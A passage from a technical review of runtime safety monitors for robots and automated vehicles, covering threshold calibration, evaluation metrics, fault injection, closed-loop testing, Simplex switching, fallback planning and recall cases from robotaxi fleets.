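Conformal calibration sets a threshold without any examples of failure. The developer collects n successful runs, records the highest suspicion score in each, and sorts these maxima from smallest to largest. For a permitted false-alarm probability α, the threshold is the k-th maximum in this list, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 runs and α = 5 percent, this is the 95th. The next successful run will then exceed the threshold with a probability of at most 5 percent, provided the runs are exchangeable, meaning that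 every order of them is equally likely. Frames within a run may depend on one another, because the method uses only one number per run. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) similarly bounds the probability of a false alarm at any point in a successful run.

The bound limits false alarms per run, so a robot arm that completes a task every two minutes could still raise 1.5 false alarms an hour at α = 5 percent. The bound does not limit missed failures, so even a monitor that assigns random scores could satisfy it.

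The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, used the method for a two-armed robot that handles cables in data centres. They warn that a changed environment, different operator behaviour, worn hardware or sensor drift can make the threshold wrong, and they recommend recalibrating during long deployments. If the perception model keeps learning, the scale of its scores can change too, and *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) finds that a fixed threshold is then insufficient. Simplifying the calculation also weakens the guarantee. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction for a limited number of runs and therefore treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

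Scores can also rise and fall during a normal task, so *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that varies with time. Liu and colleagues calibrated ReAP with six variants of this idea, some based on task progress instead of elapsed time. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps the threshold constant, because a robot in unfamiliar conditions may work more slowly and no longer match the recorded timing.

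### Preparing for unknown failures

Developers could include examples of problems, such as blur, when they choose a threshold, but they do not know which problems the robot will meet. Dang and colleagues tested whether examples of other problems help. They used 24 combinations of image set, network and monitor, and nine problems, including blur, new kinds of object and malicious changes to the image. For each problem, they tuned the threshold in four ways: on ordinary images alone, and on ordinary images plus examples of that problem, of the other eight, or of all nine.

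The threshold worked best when it was set using ordinary images plus images with only the problem that the monitor would later face. When that problem was unknown, ordinary images alone were the better choice. Adding images with the other eight problems worsened the balance between rejecting errors and accepting correct answers on one measure and did not significantly improve it on the other. In one example that Dang and colleagues examined, the mixture of problems spread the scores so widely that the chosen threshold suited none of the problems well.

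The target used for tuning mattered too. Maximising F1, which gives no credit for accepting correct answers, produced a monitor that rejected every image in 116 of 864 experiments. Dang and colleagues avoided this with the g-mean,

g = √(share of errors rejected × share of correct answers accepted)

which is zero for such a monitor. The g-mean ignores how rare failures are and what each mistake costs, so a robot's developer still needs the cost rule. The common practice of accepting 95 percent of correct answers has the same weakness. For a camera running at 10 frames per second with a nearly perfect model, it means about 1,800 needless flags an hour.

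The experiments covered only single-image classification. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried a narrower set of problems on robot arms. They reran the arm's policy with changes such as extra objects in the scene or reworded instructions, and used these runs to train the SAFE failure detector and set its threshold. They then tested the detector under stronger changes, including new tasks and different lighting.

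On a physical arm, average F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another. When Rajaprakash and colleagues used the altered runs only to set the threshold, F1 rose only to 0.45 with the first policy and hardly changed with the second. By this measure, most of the gain came from training a better detector. Raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, which is better than the improved monitor did with the first policy.

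## Testing whether a monitor makes the robot safer

A monitor that raises an alarm on every run can get a fairly good F1 score, but a robot arm that responded to every alarm would never finish a task. A good F1 score is therefore weak evidence that the monitor makes the robot safer. Engineers also have to run the robot with and without the monitor, and compare the harm the monitor prevents with the work the robot no longer completes.

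### What AUROC hides

Dang and colleagues note that researchers mostly evaluate monitors with measures that don't require choosing a threshold, such as AUROC. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of failures the monitor catches against its false-alarm rate, here the share of successes it flags, across all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen success. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and a monitor that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

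Two very different monitors can both have an area under the ROC curve of 0.8. Suppose monitor A gives 60 percent of failures a higher score than any success, but does no better than chance on the rest. Its area is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Monitor B's detection rate rises from zero in a straight line as its false-alarm rate increases, and reaches 100 percent at a false-alarm rate of 40 percent. Its area is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8.

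| False-alarm rate | Failures A catches | Failures B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 64% | 25% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |

At 10 frames per second, few robots could tolerate a false-alarm rate much above 0.1 percent, and at that rate monitor B is useless. B catches more failures than A only when the false-alarm rate exceeds 29 percent. AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100 percent, so most of it comes from rates that nobody would use. The share of failures caught at a rate the robot can tolerate is more informative.

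AUROC also gives every failure the same weight, however dangerous it is. If engineers compute it frame by frame, an alarm that comes after a collision can still raise the score. According to Dang and colleagues, a high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists, but that threshold may be hard to find.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that separate a monitor's benefit from its cost. When a monitor judges images one at a time, each measure is a share of all images:

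- The safety gain is the share that the perception model gets wrong and the monitor rejects.
- The residual hazard is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
- The availability cost is the share that the model gets right and the monitor rejects.

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the model's error rate without a monitor.

Dario and colleagues used these measures in their runway experiment. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the error rate among the accepted images.

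| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position rules | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Feature boxes | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Without a monitor, the network misread 20.2 percent of the images. With all three monitors, misread images that the monitors accepted made up 10.5 percent of the total, and correctly read images that they rejected made up 31.1 percent. The monitors roughly halved the hazard, but they rejected 40.8 percent of all images to do it. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced the hazard to 12.0 percent, only 1.5 percentage points higher than with the monitors. The network still misread accepted images almost as often as it misread images without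 monitoring.

In the heaviest simulated fog, the network misread 29.3 percent of the images. The image-statistics monitor reduced the residual hazard to 1.2 percent, but it rejected 94.7 percent of all images, most of which the network had read correctly. A monitor that rejected every image would reduce the residual hazard to zero. Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such conditions are relatively rare. Fog was also outside the domain they had specified. Their argument is reasonable for an aircraft that can abort the landing or use other instruments, but much weaker for a robot that has only its camera.

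A risk–coverage curve shows this trade-off across all thresholds. Coverage is the share of inputs that the monitor accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. The three runway monitors together had 59.2 percent coverage and 17.7 percent risk. With a good monitor, risk falls steeply as coverage shrinks, while rejecting inputs at random leaves it unchanged. A designer can use the curve to determine how much operating time the robot must give up to reach an acceptable error rate.

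Neither the curve nor the image-by-image measures count what happens after a rejection. Guerin and colleagues' general definitions do. Let S be the total safety score of everything that follows a prediction, and M the total score for progress on the task. Then, on average over the operational design domain,

safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

residual hazard = S(perfect perception) − S(with monitor)

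availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

Under these definitions the safety gain can be negative, because a needless alarm may trigger a dangerous response.

### Labelling answers right or wrong

Many researchers test monitors with labels that take no extra work to produce. They label ordinary test images as familiar and blurred images, or images from another data set, as unfamiliar, then measure how well the monitor separates the two. A monitor can score perfectly on this test and still miss many of the network's errors, as a simulated detector did in a study by Guérin and colleagues.

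The labels can also change which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 combinations of data set and network. A monitor called Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors when they labelled the networks' answers as right or wrong, but it didn't stand out when they labelled the images as familiar or unfamiliar.

In their study of the three measures, Guerin and colleagues changed the brightness of test photographs and compared two monitors, one using features from an autoencoder and the other using features from the classifier itself. The autoencoder monitor was much better at finding the altered photographs. Judged by the classifier's errors, it had a safety gain of 18.4 percent, compared with 15.8 percent for rejecting the same number of photographs at random. The monitor using the classifier's features had a safety gain of 7.4 percent, the same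 as rejecting as many photographs at random would give.

The better labels take little extra work. The test images usually come with correct answers, so developers only have to run the perception model on the images and mark where it was wrong.

### Lead time and false alarms per hour

Detection lead time is the time from the alarm to the harm that would follow without a response. An average lead time can be misleading. The median lead time for the risk estimator of Antonante and colleagues was long enough for the car to stop, but it does not show how many alarms came too late. A better measure is the share of failures for which the alarm came before the deadline. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) sets a strict deadline, counting any alarm after the first unacceptable state estimate as a miss.

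Engineers should count false alarms per hour of ordinary operation, because tests full of dangerous scenes give a monitor few chances to raise one. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety (2026)* reports that an emergency braking system missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable conflicts with a braking vehicle ahead. Only 18 trials in that set needed no braking, and the system braked in 4 of them, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 48 percent. In another set, which had 71,497 trials that needed no braking, the false-alarm rate was 1.1 percent.

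Dangerous test scenes also make alarms look more trustworthy. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts whether a car's planned path will lead to a collision, so it monitors the planner as well as perception. In simulated dangerous scenes, where about half the plans led to collisions, 95 percent of its alarms were correct at the threshold that caught half the collisions. This implies that about 2.7 percent of the collision-free plans also triggered an alarm. If only one plan in 1,000 led to a collision, and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be correct.

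### Creating failures on purpose

Real failures are too rare for most tests, so engineers use fault injection, deliberately corrupting sensor data or disturbing a sensor. The toolkit that Possenti and colleagues released can add each fault at four levels of severity and in bursts of consecutive frames. It labels every frame with the fault and its severity, so engineers can measure the detection delay from the first faulty frame. Engineers still have to check the perception model's output, because a corrupted image does not always cause an error.

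A car in a recorded drive cannot brake in response to an alarm, so engineers also inject faults into simulators. Tian and colleagues injected 24 kinds of camera and lidar fault into Baidu's Apollo software, with 100 scenarios for each. The safety violations they counted included collisions, running a red light, blocking other traffic and failing to arrive. A tilted lidar caused violations in 95 scenarios on average, a broken camera lens in 34, and a tilted camera in fewer than one. For this software, a monitor for lidar alignment is more useful than one for camera alignment.

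Tian and colleagues used a search algorithm to find the most harmful settings of each fault, so these numbers do not predict how often a tilted lidar would cause trouble on a road. They then tried to reproduce some of the violations with a real car, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, 60 percent recurred when they covered part of the camera lens with paper, and 82 percent when they tilted the lidar. They did not test a monitor, but their pairs of runs, with and without each fault, would work well for testing one.

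If developers tune a monitor on simulated raindrops and then test it on simulated raindrops, they learn little about how it will respond to smoke. To test for unknown failures, they can leave one kind of failure out of training and tuning, test on that kind, and repeat for every kind. Dang and colleagues' thresholds worked less well when they were tuned without examples of the tested problem. Published results may therefore be too optimistic if developers tuned on the kinds of failure they tested.

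### Testing the monitor and fallback together

In a closed-loop test, the robot responds to the alarm, and its response changes what the sensors measure next. Ferreira and colleagues describe the basic design, in which testers run the same scenarios with and without the monitor and count the accidents avoided and the needless interventions. A further run with perfect perception shows whether perception errors cause the accidents. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* used all three kinds of run to test a method that corrects perception errors. The car safely completed all 54 simulated scenarios with perfect perception, 9 with learned perception, and 42 with the correction.

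Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor in 53 simulated runs in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. They damaged the camera images with smoke, sun flare, noise and other problems. The monitor checked for low contrast and for detections that appeared suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car. The table compares a frame-by-frame evaluation with the outcomes of the runs.

| Evaluation | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
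|---|---|---|---|
| Frame by frame | 18.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Outcomes of the runs | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80% |

Judged frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and needlessly flagged just 6.5 percent of frames. In the runs, it prevented only about 4 of 8 accidents and reduced driving time by 80 percent. Driving time fell so much because a single flag stopped the car for good, and a false-alarm rate of 6.5 percent would produce about 14 needless flags in a 220-frame run. A real car could drive on after a false alarm, so the test exaggerates the lost driving time. It also exaggerates the safety benefit, because the simulated car stopped instantly.

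Sinha and colleagues report a better result for a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network trained on images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position and heading, and rain, snow or darkness could make it fail. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. With the permitted miss rate set to 10 percent, the aircraft never left the runway. When they simulated the stopped runs without the stop, more than 80 percent ended in failure.

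Up to a fifth of the stops were therefore unnecessary, although the monitor raised almost no false alarms by the researchers' definition. They counted perception as failed when the sideways error exceeded 1.3 m, but the aircraft could drift up to 6 m from the centreline before it left the runway. The test weather came from the same distribution as the calibration weather, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor works in kinds of weather missing from both.

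The fallback can itself cause harm. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) tested a driving model in 150 simulated scenes. Without emergency braking, the car caused a collision in 35 of them. With it, the car caused a collision in 9 of those 35 and was hit from behind in another 11. At-fault collisions in the 35 scenes therefore fell by 74 percent, but the total including rear-end collisions fell by only 43 percent. The number of rear-end collisions could differ on real roads if the simulated drivers don't react realistically.

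Guerin and colleagues found a similar problem with a drone that had to choose an emergency landing spot from a camera image. Their monitor rechecked each candidate spot, and if it rejected all of them, the drone opened a parachute where it was. The monitor removed about 80 percent of the hazard when they scored only how it rejected dangerous spots, but about a third when they scored where the drone would land, because rejecting a good spot sometimes left only worse ones.

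Sometimes the fallback is too weak. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving (2026)* analyses 30 simulated failures that happened despite its monitor. The fallback had started in all 30 but was insufficient, so detecting more failures would not have helped.

A closed-loop test also needs a control for the effect of the fallback itself. *Dual Stress* (2026) re-ran 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment its navigation monitor had raised an alarm. This prevented 82 of them, so those alarms evidently came early enough. But braking at other times might have prevented many of the same collisions, and the paper acknowledges that it lacks this comparison.

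Collisions are rare even in simulators, so engineers also count more common events. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares each braking decision with the true simulated scene and counts how often the car failed to brake and how often it braked hard for no reason. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes measures that work without a closed loop. It calculates how much speed the car would needlessly lose because of a false detection and how hard it would have to brake for a missed object.

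### How little a perfect record proves

Suppose a monitor misses each failure with probability p, and the failures are independent. The probability that it catches all of N failures is (1 − p)^N. To find the largest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, engineers set this probability to 5 percent and solve for p:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

If a monitor catches all n failures in a test, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n, where 3 approximates −ln 0.05. With 30 failures, that bound is about 10 percent. They need 300 failures without a miss to get below about 1 percent, and 3,000 to get below about 0.1 percent. A single miss among 300 raises the bound from 1 to about 1.6 percent.

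The failures have to be independent, so 50 frames of the same overlooked pedestrian count as one failure. The lidar check of Bansal and colleagues missed none of 7,565 labelled obstacles, which would put the bound on its miss rate at 0.04 percent if the obstacles were all independent. But they came from only 16 scenes, and if the check detects either all or none of the obstacles in a scene, the bound is about 17 percent. The correct bound is probably between these two.

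Collecting enough real failures can take years. If perception fails dangerously once every 10,000 hours, collecting 300 failures takes 3 million hours, or more than eight years for 100 cars each driving 10 hours a day. The developers would update the software many times in that period, and Guerin and colleagues stress that results for one perception model do not carry over to another. Engineers can collect injected faults much faster, but the bound then applies only to the mixture of faults they chose.

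Conformal calibration is similarly limited by the number of recorded failures. With n recorded failures, the method of Sinha and colleagues cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/(n + 1) unless it raises an alarm every time. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 5 percent therefore requires at least 19 recorded failures, and guaranteeing 1 percent requires at least 99.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer deciding whether a monitor is good enough for a particular robot should ask its developers for

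- the share of failures caught before the deadline, and the false alarms per hour of ordinary operation, both at the threshold the robot will use,
- the counts behind every percentage, including how many separate drives or places they came from,
- separate results for each kind of failure, with that kind left out of training and tuning,
- a comparison with a monitor that raises the same number of alarms at random,
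- a table of how each scenario ended with and without the monitor, including needless stops and any harm from the fallback, and
- the versions of the perception model, monitor and fallback they tested, with a plan for repeating the tests after an update.

The table of outcomes matters most because it is the only item on the list that directly measures harm to people and the robot.

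## Slowing down and switching to a backup controller

A robot that stopped completely at every alarm would lose much of its working time to false alarms. Designers therefore give robots several responses, from small adjustments to a complete stop. The table lists common responses for a car.

| Response | Example | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Widen margins | Follow the car ahead at 3 seconds instead of 2 | A slightly raised suspicion score, or light haze |
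| Slow down | Drop from 77 to 38 km/h | Signs that the sensing range has shrunk |
| Drop functions | No overtaking or lane changes | Loss of a sensor that these functions need, such as a side camera |
| Switch perception source | Use the lidar's detections instead of the camera's | Tests that identify the faulty source and confirm that the other one works |
| Stop | Brake in the lane | No source good enough for driving even slowly, or a likely obstacle close ahead |

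The later responses need stronger and more specific evidence. Slowing down makes sense whichever sensor is wrong, but if the car misidentifies which sensor is faulty, it will switch to a backup controller that relies on the faulty one. Stopping comes last because a stopped car can itself be a hazard. The car doesn't have to go through these responses in order. For example, if its lidar detects something solid 30 m ahead, it should brake at once.

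### Margins and functions

*VLM-CASE* (2026), a method for adapting a car's safety margins to its surroundings, adds a buffer to the following distance. The buffer grows as speed rises and visibility ahead falls, slowly at first and then steeply. Like the buffer in a safety filter, the longer gap makes up for an error of a few metres but not for a car that is missing from the state estimate.

Limits on speed, distance and braking must be consistent with one another. *Driving Through Uncertainty* (2025) uses a language model to choose limits for a simulated car that has lost parts of its camera image. In one example, the model caps speed at 40 km/h and deceleration at 3 m/s², and sets a minimum braking distance of 25 m. Stopping from 40 km/h at that deceleration takes 20.6 m, which leaves only 0.4 seconds to react. If the cap on deceleration also applied in emergencies, the car would need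 a lower speed or a longer distance.

A company can disable a function across its whole fleet. Waymo's robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes in eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and in three more on November 9. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo responded by removing freeway trips from its service. This keeps the cars out of closed freeway lanes even if they still can't recognise them.

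A response can also be too weak. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that "may slow but not stop" on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane they might not be able to cross. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. In the defect described, the cars had detected the water, so a better perception monitor would not have helped.

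### A speed limit from the sensing range

Suppose a car reliably detects obstacles up to a distance R. It needs a time τ to detect the obstacle and apply the brakes, and then decelerates at a. The stopping condition that set the monitor's deadline, vτ + v²/2a ≤ R, then also sets the highest permitted speed:

v = a(√(τ² + 2R/a) − τ)

Bansal and colleagues used the same relation to set the top speed for their lidar obstacle check. With R = 60 m, τ = 1 s and a = 6 m/s², the limit is about 21.5 m/s (77 km/h). If fog cuts the range R by two-thirds, to 20 m, the limit falls by roughly half, to about 10.6 m/s (38 km/h).

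The formula requires an accurate value of R, which a perception failure puts in doubt. If the software uses 60 m but the true range is 40 m, the car travels at 21.5 m/s and hits a stationary obstacle at about 15.5 m/s. If the true range is 20 m, the car hits the obstacle at the full 21.5 m/s, before the brakes take effect.

A car can estimate R from the distances at which objects have recently entered its state estimate, but an empty road provides no such data. Designers can also measure R in advance for each kind of weather and have the car use the shortest value among the kinds that the monitor cannot rule out. Roadside weather stations are a third source. *Quantile-Physics Hybrid Framework for Safe-Speed Recommendation under Diverse Weather Conditions* (2026) computes speed limits in ten-minute steps from the visibility and road grip that these stations measure. The measurements don't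 depend on the car's sensors, but they can miss a fog bank between two stations. They also describe how far a driver can see, which may differ from a detector's range.

Slowing down also takes time. Braking gently at 2 m/s², the car needs 5.4 seconds and 87 m to slow from 21.5 to 10.6 m/s, and it is above its new limit the whole way. This is another reason to begin slowing on weak evidence.

### The Simplex architecture

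Slowing a car down leaves the same software in control. To switch control to other software, engineers use the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a complex controller that performs well but has no guarantee, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical machines without endangering them.

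The switch must happen while the simple controller can still succeed. A car at 25 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 52 m to stop. If it is 40 m from a broken-down van, it has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which applies the idea to mobile networks, therefore distinguishes three nested sets of states:

trigger set ⊆ recoverable set ⊆ safe set

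The safe set contains every state without harm, and the recoverable set contains the states from which the backup controller can prevent harm. The monitor raises an alarm when the system leaves a third set, the trigger set. For the car, the recoverable set begins 52 m from the van. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel another 10 m before it starts braking, so the trigger set should begin at about 62 m. According to the paper, designers often confuse the safe set with the recoverable set, and a monitor built on that mistake raises the alarm too late.

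In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) determined when a backup controller could safely take over a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path on a pavement. The complex controller was a neural network, and the backup was a standard steering rule limited to 0.5 m/s. They ran the backup in about 1.19 million simulations to find the positions and headings from which it always returned the robot to the path. From these states, the robot strayed at most 0.68 m. The robot can move 5 cm between checks, so they moved the switching boundary inwards by 5 cm.

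They then simulated each controller 30 times on a track with sharp corners.

| Controller | Largest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Network with training cut short | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
| The same network with the backup | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |
| Fully trained network | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| The same network with the backup | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Backup alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |

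The backup kept both networks within the 1 m limit, but the poorly trained one strayed 0.94 m, more than the predicted 0.68 m, because the earlier simulations had not covered corners this sharp. On this track, the fully trained network with its backup was no faster than the backup alone, but on a gently curving track it was about 9 percent faster. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that switch less cautiously by using several backups instead of one.

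Like a safety filter, Simplex is vulnerable to perception failures because its switch relies on the state estimate. If the estimate has drifted 1 m to the left, both controllers steer along the wrong line and the switch detects no deviation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore proposes a monitor that also checks whether the assumptions behind the safety argument still hold. A perception monitor can supply part of that check.

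### Keeping a recovery plan ready

If a robot chooses a fallback only after the alarm, it may be too late. A delivery drone that loses its camera above a busy road can't land there, and it may no longer be able to find the pavement. Sinha and colleagues solve this with fallback-safe model predictive control. As in ordinary model predictive control, the robot plans a short series of commands, carries out the first and then plans again, but it makes two plans at every step instead of one.

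The first plan pursues the task. The second leads to a recovery set, a set of states in which the robot can stay safe without the failed perception system, such as standing on the ground in a field. The second plan may use only measurements that don't depend on that system, such as tilt and velocity. Let X_k be all the states the robot could be in after k steps of the second plan, allowing for wind and for normal perception errors. The two plans must satisfy

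- X_k lies within the safe states for k = 0, …, T,
- X_{T+1} lies within the recovery set, and
- both plans begin with the same command.

The method works because the last condition ensures that each action the robot takes is also the first step of a workable recovery plan. If the alarm comes at the next step, the robot carries out the rest of that plan, which requires no new camera data.

Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that had to cross a road and could land only on either side. With their method, the drone slowed down and stayed able to land on the near side. It switched to the far side once it had found a safe plan for getting there. When the drone instead looked for a landing place only after its camera had failed, it came down on the road. In a second test, the drone was using a camera to land when its position estimate became random. It climbed away when using the method, but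 crashed when using an ordinary controller that assumed reliable perception.

Both drone tests used a monitor that was perfect by construction, so they demonstrate only the value of the planning. The aircraft taxiing experiment used a real monitor, but its fallback was simply to brake. The guarantee requires that perception errors stay within the chosen bound until the alarm. Widening the bound triggers the fallback less often but makes the robot cautious all the time. The method also assumes that the remaining measurements are always accurate.

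### A second perception path without AI

A robot that must keep moving after an alarm needs another way to perceive obstacles. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) propose a car with two perception paths. The main path runs several neural networks, and a voting step removes any whose output differs too much from the rest. The backup path groups lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, with rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.

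Each path has its own trigger. A "function monitor" compares the networks' detections within a zone around the car, which grows with the car's speed, and can exclude a network from the vote. An "anomaly monitor" checks the camera image for unfamiliar content and is meant to switch the car to the backup path, where it could continue with restrictions or come to a controlled stop.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera network classified the box as a truck, but the lidar network did not classify it as a vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop. In the other test, a person lay in the car's path. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture, and the car stopped again. After the researchers retrained the network on the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor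 no longer raised an alert.

Both tests are demonstrations without error rates. The first used only two networks, too few for a majority vote, and the second reused the scene on which the network had just been retrained. Most importantly, both ended in an emergency stop, so Aslam and colleagues have not yet validated the switch to the backup path, which is the main new part of the design. That path may also have trouble with the person on the ground, since someone lying down doesn't fit an upright cylinder.

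### Does the backup depend on what failed?

A designer can test a backup on paper by going through the list of failures and checking what still works after each one. The table does this for a car that normally relies on a camera network and has a simple lidar obstacle check as its backup.

| Failure | Does the backup still work? |
|---|---|
| Low sun blinds the camera | Usually |
| The network overlooks a wheelchair user | Probably, because the check needs only a solid object |
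| Dense fog | No, because fog also blocks the lidar |
| The lidar shifts on its mount | Not reliably, because it puts obstacles in the wrong place |
| The shared power supply fails | No |

The backup may also use information from the software it is supposed to replace. In Bansal and colleagues' Synergistic Simplex design, the lidar check may use a neural network's output only if that output neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor comes from it. This rule allows lane detection but excludes any processing step that supplies the obstacle detector, because one fault there could disable both the detector and the check.

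A check that uses lane information can respond less drastically. If an obstacle that perception missed is in the next lane, the car releases the accelerator instead of braking. In simulation, the car completed 7 of 10 such runs, compared with 1 of 10 when the check ignored lanes, and it never hit anything. In a separate test, the check passed an obstacle's location to the planner, which completed the route in 29 of 39 runs.

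However, the rule covers only dependencies between functions. The lane and obstacle detectors in the experiment used the same sensor data, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both. Bansal and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every sensor works. They also assume that obstacles stand still.

The same input can also crash both controllers. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes BFT++, a system that sends each sensor reading to the backup after a short delay. If a reading crashes the main controller, the system deletes that reading before the backup processes it. This protects against crashes but not plausible wrong answers, and it leaves the backup with slightly old data.

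### Rapid switching

A monitor's score often hovers around its threshold, which may make the robot switch back and forth between controllers several times a second. A car that keeps braking and accelerating is uncomfortable for its passengers and hard for other drivers to predict. Switching can make a robot unstable even when each controller is stable by itself, because each switch may cause a brief swing before the new controller settles.

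A common remedy for rapid switching is hysteresis, which uses two thresholds. For example, the car might slow down when the score rises above 0.6 and speed up again only when it falls below 0.3. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that the gap between the thresholds guarantees a minimum time between switches, provided the score changes smoothly. A score that a network computes separately for each frame can jump across the gap, so designers also need a timer.

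The timer enforces a minimum dwell time, the shortest time that a controller must stay in charge. Suppose that under either controller a deviation shrinks to at most κρᵗ times its original size after t steps, where κ ≥ 1 allows for the initial swing and ρ < 1 is the rate of decay. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) requires a dwell time of

τ_dwell > log κ / log(1/ρ)

which makes κρᵗ smaller than 1 by the time of the next switch. With κ = 3 and ρ = 0.9, this means at least 11 steps. If the robot switched every 5 steps, the deviation could grow by as much as 77 percent between switches.

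That rule delays every switch, which is dangerous if the robot needs its backup immediately. Jäger and colleagues apply the dwell time only to switches back to the network. Their robot can switch to the backup at any moment, but it returns to the network only after 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery in their simulations, and only if the network's next step would keep it in the recoverable region. The long wait is one reason the robot was so slow on the track with sharp corners.

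### When to resume

Waiting gives a controller time to settle but does not fix the cause of a perception failure, such as a dirty lens. Before resuming normal operation, a robot should confirm that the cause of the alarm is gone, rebuild its state estimate from new measurements, and have positive evidence that the space it is about to enter is free. Designers can also limit how many times a robot may resume, so that a car with a recurring fault stays in degraded mode until someone inspects it. The method of Sinha and colleagues never switches back, so it does not have to decide when resuming is safe.

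NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a failure in San Francisco on May 8, 2025. A person on an electric scooter ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground right beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the person, who had minor injuries from the collision. Zoox found that a vehicle stationary or moving at less than 0.5 m/s could lose track of someone lying next to it and drive off. The company suspended driverless operation, updated the software by May 21 and recalled 270 vehicles.

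When a person's track disappears, either the person has left or the software has lost them. A vehicle that treats both cases as a clear path can pass every check on its speed and braking and still run someone over. A safer rule would keep the person in the state estimate until a sensor has observed them leaving or has measured the space beside the vehicle as empty. Zoox's vehicles have a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, and a designer could require the staff's approval before a vehicle moves off after a collision.

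Some Waymo cars have stopped correctly but then driven on too soon. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus could drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The update did not end the problem, though the number of reports doesn't show whether it became rarer per mile. Later that month, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles that might not stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals, and Rivers reports that it was still working on a remedy.

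## Stopping a road vehicle

When slowing down or switching controllers is not enough, an automated vehicle has to end its trip in a stable stopped state, called the minimal risk condition. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) calls the driving that brings the vehicle to this state the minimal risk manoeuvre. The manoeuvre is meant to produce the safest stop the vehicle can achieve, not the quickest, so emergency braking for an obstacle is a separate function. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the system can't return to normal driving by itself.

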